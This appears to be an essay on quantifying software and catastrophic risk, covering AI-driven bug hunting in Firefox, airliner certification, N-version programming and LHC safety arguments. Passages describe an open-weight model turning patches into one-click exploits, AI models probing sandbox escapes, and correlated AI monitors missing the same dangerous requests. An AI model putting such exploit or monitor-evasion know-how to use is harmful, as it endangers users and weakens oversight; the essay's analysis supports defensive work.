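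Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the method. The system gives the model part of the code, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks for a test that triggers the bug. The system then runs the test, which filters out reports that merely sound plausible. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Two of the bugs it described from its recent searches were 15 and 20 years old.

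An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to break into someone's computer through Firefox, because the browser uses defence in depth and runs each website in its own sandbox. Mozilla's logs show the models repeatedly trying to escape the sandbox by a route that had worked for human researchers a few years earlier. They failed because engineers had since changed the design to block the whole route instead of fixing its flaws one at a time.

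Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that it will be able to find them all. Its engineers have found no type of vulnerability that people can detect and the model can't. They also haven't seen the model find anything that an elite researcher could not have found, which they attribute to Firefox's modular design. They expect defenders to benefit as flaws become easier to find, because attackers used to gain an advantage by spending months on a single flaw that nobody else had noticed. A footnote adds the condition that people must still be able to understand the code as AI writes more of it.

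Any single version of a program has finitely many flaws, but Firefox keeps changing. Suppose that new code adds 20 flaws a month and that each month's search finds half of the flaws present. The number of flaws settles at 40 before each search and 20 after it. A better search would lower both numbers, but Firefox would reach zero flaws only if the search found every flaw or new code stopped adding them.

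The counts from later months do not yet show the supply of flaws running out. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post named after Mozilla's, gives the monthly figures up to April. The July figure comes from Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 153 (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) covers the first of October's two main releases, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 fixes in the second.

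| Period | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | about 22 | Security bugs fixed |
| April 2026 | 423 | Security bugs fixed |
| July 2026, Firefox 153 | 63 | Advisory entries, three of which bundle an unstated number of bugs |
| October 2026, Firefox 158 and 159 | 244 | Advisory entries, with a separate entry for each memory bug |

The July figure can't be compared with the others. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that the April advisory covered the 271 bugs from the Mythos search in only 41 entries. By October, according to Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), every memory bug that its own staff found had its own entry, so the October total is closer to a count of bugs. That total is more than half the April figure and about eleven times the 2025 average, and it leaves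 out smaller updates released that month.

These numbers also reflect how hard people are looking. The Mozilla security team's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) warns that counts of public entries are not a reliable measure of security, since companies do not have to publish the flaws they find themselves. A high count may mean that Firefox is getting safer quickly. However, OpenAI later reported finding 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities with its model GPT-6 Cyber, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). This suggests that the April search missed many flaws, unless most of the 81 were in new code. Mozilla's engineers had written in May that there were still more flaws to find.

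The search has also given the Firefox team more repair work. Security repairs take up 27% of its engineering effort, compared with about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

Even a repaired flaw remains dangerous until users install the update. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can study a repair before the new version ships. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. This undercuts the hope that browser attacks will remain affordable only to governments, and it strongly supports Mozilla's decision to speed up its release schedule in September.

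### Saxe's objections

In October 2026 the security researcher Joshua Saxe replied to the general hope that AI will soon secure all code. *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) borrows a comparison between searching for bugs and fishing in a murky lake. If the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or the angler may need a net. Likewise, if a search stops finding bugs, there may be none left, or finding the rest may take a different method.

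Ecologists have a partial answer to this problem. Suppose two independent searches of the same version of a program find 200 and 100 bugs, with 50 in common. The second search caught a quarter of the bugs that the first one found, so if it also caught a quarter of all bugs, there are about 400 in total, of which about 150 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some bugs are hard for both searches to find, which is likely when similar AI models do the searching. The method also can't be applied to the Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber results, because Mozilla had already fixed the bugs Mythos found, so GPT-6 Cyber couldn't find them again.

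Saxe's deeper objection is that some flaws are not visible in the code. He imagines a medical database where only doctors who are US citizens may view patient records. The program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens, and the rule is not written in the code. An AI that reads the program perfectly cannot tell that this is a mistake. It might have to ask someone, and the hospital may not have decided who should have access. By contrast, an AI can recognise a memory error without knowing what the program is for.

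He adds that modern programs are often parts of larger systems spread across organisations that do not share their code, so nobody can check the whole system. A proof about one part must therefore make assumptions about the others. In his example, a program provably does no harm as long as the data it receives are safe, and its developers feed it data from websites they trust. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees that the program does no harm, because the data may be unsafe.

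Saxe and Mozilla largely agree about memory errors. Saxe accepts that cheap AI can find and fix many of them, and that defenders can now make attacks on important software quite expensive. His examples are evidence against the stronger claim that all defects can be found, if a defect means any way a program can fail to do what people want, but they don't show that every specification is hopelessly incomplete. A kernel has a narrow job that experts can describe in detail, which is part of why the seL4 proof was possible. Saxe also points out that an AI worm could spread by persuading people to hand over their passwords, without exploiting any bug.

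### AI with provable safety

Some researchers want to extend proof from kernels to advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that people can control an AI far more intelligent than themselves only if it provably meets their requirements. Even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They propose that AI systems write programs together with proofs, and that hardware run only programs whose proofs pass a check. People would not have to trust or understand the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one.

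In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, divide the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The certificate can give an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out entirely, and the world model can allow for uncertainty about how the world works.

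This arrangement resembles the seL4 proof, but the world model is much harder to get right than a model of a processor. For a machine that makes DNA to order, engineers could probably prove that the software never produces a sequence on a given list. Proving that it never produces a sequence able to start a pandemic would require a model of how unfamiliar viruses behave in human bodies and spread through populations. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson similarly argues that proofs provide strong guarantees about symbols, but that the most important threats arise in a physical world too complex to model and measure in the necessary detail.

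Supporters can reply that an incomplete model can still be useful. If its designers deliberately overstate what could go wrong, a proof based on it will err on the side of caution. This works well when engineers know the possible dangers and can limit them, as with a robot that must stay inside a fence. It works less well against an adversary, who may use a route the model leaves out, as in the Meltdown attack. An AI that communicates with people could also cause harm by persuading them, and nobody has a model of persuasion precise enough to support a proof. The proposal is therefore much more convincing for narrow systems than for a general AI that acts freely in the world.

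Mozilla's approach transfers even less easily to AI models. Mozilla is confident that a search can find every flaw in Firefox because people designed the browser in modules that they can reason about. Nobody designed the billions of learned numbers inside an AI model in this way. Searching for jailbreaks can still make a model safer, but Mozilla's argument gives no reason to think that the search will find them all.

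### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs much faster than people can, which removes the main reason so little software has been proved correct. Klein and colleagues explain that they left out the assembly code and the start-up code to make the best use of limited resources, not because such proofs were impossible. The same is probably true of much of the connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found 11 of their 16 bugs. If proofs were quick to write, developers could prove both kinds of code correct and renew the proofs whenever the code changed.

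Using AI to write proofs can also expose mistakes in a specification, as the work on seL4 did. If a developer asks an AI to prove that no nurse can open a patient's record, and the AI finds a case in which a nurse can, somebody will have to decide whether that is an error. But the developer has to think of asking. The abstract specification of seL4 took only about four person-months to write, so automating proofs would save nearly all the labour of verification, though people would still have to make these decisions. If the AI writes the specification too, people still have to read it, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof even if the theorem isn't the one they needed.

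A proof also cannot show that its model of the physical world is accurate. Before 2018, processor models ignored the traces left in the cache, so a faster prover would have produced more theorems with the same omission. Researchers discovered it by experimenting on real chips, and they could safely repeat those experiments as often as they liked. That would not be possible if the first serious error in a world model let an AI cause a catastrophe.

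## Airliner software and the one-in-a-billion standard

Airliner designers also cannot wait for a serious error to occur before acting, because the first one may kill everyone on board. Aviation regulators therefore ask for evidence in advance that such errors will be extremely rare, and they define "extremely rare" numerically.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airliners in the United States. Its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by how bad their effects would be and sets the lowest allowed probability for the worst ones.

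| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all airplanes of a given type. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

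According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion standard comes from the aim that all of an airplane's systems together cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large airplane has about 100 failure conditions that could be fatal, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one accident in a billion hours. The standard therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole airplane.

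For hardware, manufacturers can reach such a figure by multiplication. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a hidden fault no more than a thousandth of the time, and the part it backs up fails once in a million hours. Multiplying these gives at most one catastrophe in a billion hours. Tests and service records can support each figure, but multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent.

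### Why tests cannot show it

Software does not wear out. Its flaws are there from the start, and each causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. The failures therefore look random from outside, and one can ask how much testing it would take to show that they are rare enough.

Suppose a program gets through n independent trials without failing. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

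(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

If each hour of operation counts as a trial, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

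NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a slightly stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies of the software running side by side, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

Computing has become much cheaper since then, and a million simulated copies could now accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that such tests are valid only if inputs appear as often as in real operation and testers can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. To support a one-in-a-billion claim, a simulator would have to cover situations that arise once in a billion hours,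 including some that no designer has thought of. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can credibly show failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands.

Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough. In an earlier experiment whose data Butler and Finelli used, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the same trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs. But the bugs that survive longest are those that appear least often, and finding the 23rd would take about another 340,000 years.

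A long record without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. The system therefore has only a 50% chance of doubling its record.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its numerical requirement. The FAA does not require them to. It accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing requirements, reviewing designs and checking code. The process is stricter where a failure would do more harm. It is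 a sensible way to get good software, but it doesn't measure the failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers usually know very little about how much such a process adds to the reliability of a particular program.

### Several versions of one program

Software might be able to reach one in a billion the way hardware can, by multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer runs them all and uses the majority answer.

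Butler and Finelli calculated what this could achieve with three versions that run once a second and each give a wrong answer one time in a million. If their errors are independent, the chance that two of them err together during an hour is about one in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be as high as 1%.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two universities to write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those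 of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students had found the same parts of the problem hard, without copying from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

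Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They also did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Airbus uses diverse programs in its flight controls, and in 2012 Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in them despite an enormous number of flight hours. But the experiment showed that engineers can't simply assume versions fail independently and multiply their failure probabilities. Testing can't justify that assumption either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

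Researchers have recently returned to the question because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs in three programming languages that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

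Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, largely because good programs outvoted a few bad ones. But at least one group in twenty still failed 419 times, presumably because two of its members shared a mistake. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the versions.

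### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply the numbers by changing what one of them means. They started with the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system's main channel is a program of about 100,000 lines, and its secondary channel is a much simpler hard-wired system. Either can shut the reactor down.

Nobody could plausibly claim that the main channel, A, has no flaws, so engineers estimate the probability pA that it fails when the reactor needs it. The secondary channel, B, may be simple enough to have no design flaw at all. For B they estimate a different quantity, pB, the probability that it contains any flaw that could ever make it fail. The argument then runs as follows (leaving aside worn-out parts, which engineers understand better):

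1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B, which doesn't depend on what the reactor happens to need today. For given values of pA and pB, A's failure is therefore no evidence about it, and the probability is at most pA × pB.

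Step 4 does not work for two ordinary failure rates, because when A fails, the situation is probably difficult, and B is then more likely to fail too.

A probability of perfection is also easier to support with evidence. A proof or a thorough inspection bears directly on whether a flaw exists, but nobody knows how to convert this evidence into an hourly failure rate. The chance of a flaw doesn't need to be tiny, either. If tests show that A fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and experts are 99% sure that B is perfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. A system that has a 99% chance of being perfect also has at least a 99% chance of never failing through a design flaw, however long it runs.

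The weak point is any flaw the two channels share, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor requires. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding about one in 100,000 to the estimated chance of failure to account for such common causes. In the example, this raises the total from one to 11 in a million. That is far better than tests alone could show, but nowhere near one in a billion.

The 99% is also a judgement, since no one can count how many similar systems turned out to be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues add in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. An assessor who sees channel A fail in tests may doubt that the developers understood the job, and so trust channel B less.

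### The Boeing 737 MAX

A misunderstanding of this kind caused two airliner crashes, which together killed 346 people. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both airplanes had a program called MCAS, which was designed to push the nose down when a sensor showed the airplane flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Each airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

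The rule against single failures did not exclude this design because it covers only catastrophic conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without simulating the false sensor reading, so its test pilots never faced the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that came with it on the real flights. A congressional inquiry later found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

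The FAA's guidance allows such an assumption into the calculation. The agency considers it infeasible to estimate how likely a crew is to make an error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds successfully, which in effect sets the chance of human failure to zero. Suppose the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and pilots fail to recover one time in a hundred. Crashes would then occur once every 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the permitted rate.

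MCAS did what its specification required. The error was in an assumption about how pilots would respond, so a formal proof that the code met the specification would not have prevented either crash.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, although the standard calls for none. The agency let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the MAX for about 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. Following a law Congress passed in 2020, the FAA now puts more weight on documenting how quickly pilots are supposed to respond. It also tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew does not act.

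### How airliners became safe anyway

Flying is nevertheless very safe. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. From 1968 to 1977 the figure was one in 350,000. The risk per boarding has roughly halved every nine years, though growth in traffic offsets some of the effect on the number of deaths worldwide.

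One-in-a-billion calculations can't explain this record by themselves. Nor can the record confirm them, because 5,000 airplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to accumulate three billion hours. The fleet does experience failures that are much more common than the calculations allow, and the industry is very good at acting on them. Airplanes carry recorders that survive crashes. Independent investigators publish their findings to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, so that investigators can learn from events that hurt nobody. And because airplanes of one type are nearly identical, a regulator that learns of a defect in one can order repairs to all of them.

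In 1999, after a Boeing 737 with a rudder fault had crashed near Pittsburgh, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that future airliners have a reliable backup for the system that moves the rudder. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revises rules dating from 1970, addresses that recommendation 25 years later. It also limits the risk from hidden faults that become catastrophic when one more part fails, which the old rules had not prevented.

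### Applying the limits to AI

The rule of three also applies to AI models. If testers send a chatbot 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all, they can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one in a thousand requests of the same kind. A million such requests could still produce up to a thousand harmful answers. The bound holds only for requests that resemble the sample, and attackers can send different ones, so the test result is much weaker evidence of security than of safety.

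Having one model check another runs into the problem Knight and Leveson found. The 2026 studies tested programming, not monitoring, but models that make the same mistakes in geometry may well miss the same dangerous request, especially if they come from the same developer. A company that multiplies the miss rates of two such monitors will probably overstate its protection.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety assurance, apply the two-channel idea to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend that engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which can be built and checked by conventional means. They acknowledge that a guard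 often needs AI itself, since a device that stops a self-driving car before a collision, for example, has to recognise a pedestrian.

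## The Large Hadron Collider and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Airliners became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Nobody would be left to learn from an accident that destroyed the Earth, so the case for switching on a machine that might cause one has to rest on argument. In 1999 people began to worry that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then nearing completion at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might destroy the Earth. The worry returned in 2008, when the European laboratory CERN was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Physics World reported that Walter Wagner, who had trained as a nuclear physicist, and Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop it.

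Colliders make particles crash into each other at almost the speed of light, which concentrates energy in a tiny space. Most of the concern was about two possible products:

- A microscopic black hole could swallow the planet from within if it lasted long enough and stayed inside the Earth. By Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make one. It might if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, as some speculative theories propose.
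- A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two types of quark in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei and turn them into more strange matter, until it had converted the whole Earth.

The RHIC safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), listed four conditions for a dangerous strangelet and gave reasons to doubt each one. CERN's own safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), added that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. It compared the chance of one forming in the hot debris of a collision to that of making an ice cube in a furnace.

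### The cosmic-ray argument and its gap

The main argument that the LHC was safe was that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and some carry far more energy than any particle in the LHC. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy to match an LHC collision have struck the planet since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, which is much larger, has survived about a billion.

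But the two sorts of collision differ in how fast their products move. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on, so anything heavy they create may be moving slowly. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, and whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A dangerous particle from a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while the same particle from the LHC might stay inside it.

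*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) works out when this difference matters. Matter slows an electrically charged black hole much as it slows any other charged particle. The Earth would stop the lighter charged black holes that the LHC could make, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. But a neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity. It would hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. So the survival of the Earth and the Sun is not evidence that stable, neutral black holes are harmless.

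### Evidence from dense stars

Most physicists think such black holes cannot exist. Theory predicts that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, although no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly when CERN wrote its report. A charged black hole would lose its charge by a process that depends on very similar physics, so it seems unlikely that a black hole could become neutral without also evaporating. Giddings and Mangano assumed that it could, and examined what would happen next.

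The argument that a black hole made by the collider would not destroy the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the familiar weak one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was consumed. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed many white dwarfs. These burnt-out stars have about the mass of the Sun in a body the size of the Earth, and are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. In a theory with seven dimensions of space and time, for example, the black hole would consume the star within about 80 million years. Astronomers have found suitable white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

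Together, these ranges cover every possible distance, and they overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide further evidence, but this evidence depends on less certain assumptions about cosmic rays.

Safe operation of the collider could not have replaced the astronomical evidence. If there are six dimensions, a trapped black hole might need tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth, so a few decades without harm would prove little. The argument also has to be redone for more powerful machines. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* endorsed it for the LHC but warned that the white-dwarf evidence would need further work at much higher energies. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's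 energy.

### The formula for flawed arguments

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why no single argument can support a figure like that. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

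P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. It is the only term in the formula that a safety report normally estimates.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total is

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.9999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

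The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. About 99% of it comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed. Even if the report had proved the catastrophe impossible, the total would still be about one in ten million, because a proof can rest on false assumptions, as the processor flaws of 2018 showed.

The correction matters only when the stated risk is tiny and the stakes are huge. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same chance of a flaw would have made almost no difference.

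### How often scientific arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in published research and other careful work. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the retraction rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. From this Ord and colleagues infer that it is not unreasonable to assume risk analysts have a one in 1,000 chance of a slip in each simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

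A correct calculation is not enough, because an argument can also fail through its theory or its model:

| Part of the argument | Failure | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years | Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth |
| Model | A 1954 nuclear test, Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 | The designers overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium |
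| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 | One piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric |

A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long argument. In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues argued from the rate of exploding stars that the risk of a strangelet disaster at RHIC was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

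These rates are a rough guide at best. Many errors are rounding mistakes that leave the conclusion intact, and physicists may be more careful than the average author. On the other hand, most flawed papers are never retracted, and the collider debate itself produced a serious flaw. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is biased evidence. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would find their own planet intact however common such disasters were. (White dwarfs largely avoid this problem, since many could have disappeared without harming anyone on Earth.)

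Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the argument. They reasoned that if disasters were common, most civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed earlier than ours. They used the Earth's late formation to derive an upper limit of 10⁻¹² per year on the risk from accelerators. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the repair contained "a fundamental error". A black hole cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so planets that form late are in no more danger than planets that form early. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that could wipe out a region before it had any planets. Kent's objection is much weaker there, but two rounds of correction suggest that one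 in 10,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw.

### Objections to the formula

The least certain number in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it is. In the example, changing it from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the total to 1.1 in a billion, close to the stated figure. The formula therefore shows that a very low estimate is unreliable, but we cannot conclude from it that the true risk is high.

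Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that anyone who claimed a figure that low should give a substantive argument for it. Giddings and Mangano's paper arguably contains one. For a catastrophe to happen, extra dimensions would have to exist, black holes would have to fail to evaporate, and the paper's reasoning about white dwarfs would have to be wrong, and an error about white dwarfs would not make either of the other two conditions true.

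This is also why several independent arguments are safer than one. If each is enough to establish safety, the case fails only when all of them are flawed, just as chlorine escapes only when every barrier fails. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way. But arguments can share a flaw, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Giddings and Mangano assembled all the arguments in their case, and those arguments all depend on some of the same physics.

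Another objection is that the formula could be used to condemn almost any new experiment, or even dropping a pencil, because no safety argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works less well for research at the edge of knowledge, where somebody can usually imagine a way for an experiment to cause disaster. The expected harm of such research has to be weighed against its expected benefits, and it may be impossible to estimate either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection about tiny probabilities of vast losses and replies that it does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

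The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues calculate that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, a reader should still raise a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million. (This uses their own example, in which the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000.)

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment can go ahead. He found that nobody had seriously examined the question. The physicists whom the laboratories consulted had relied on their own judgement, which was sometimes poor. The first version of the RHIC safety study described an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, its authors removed the phrase but declined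 to say what risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation on the basis of the revised study.

Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit on the risk, two in a billion per year, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But a risk at that limit would give a 63% chance of disaster over that time. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the limit allows a risk of one in 50 million, or 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

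He accepted that these figures were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance on offer, he argued, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were really that high. He discussed several possible standards:

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Limit that Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly set for the first bomb tests | 3 in a million |
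| No more than the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid | about 1 in a billion per year |
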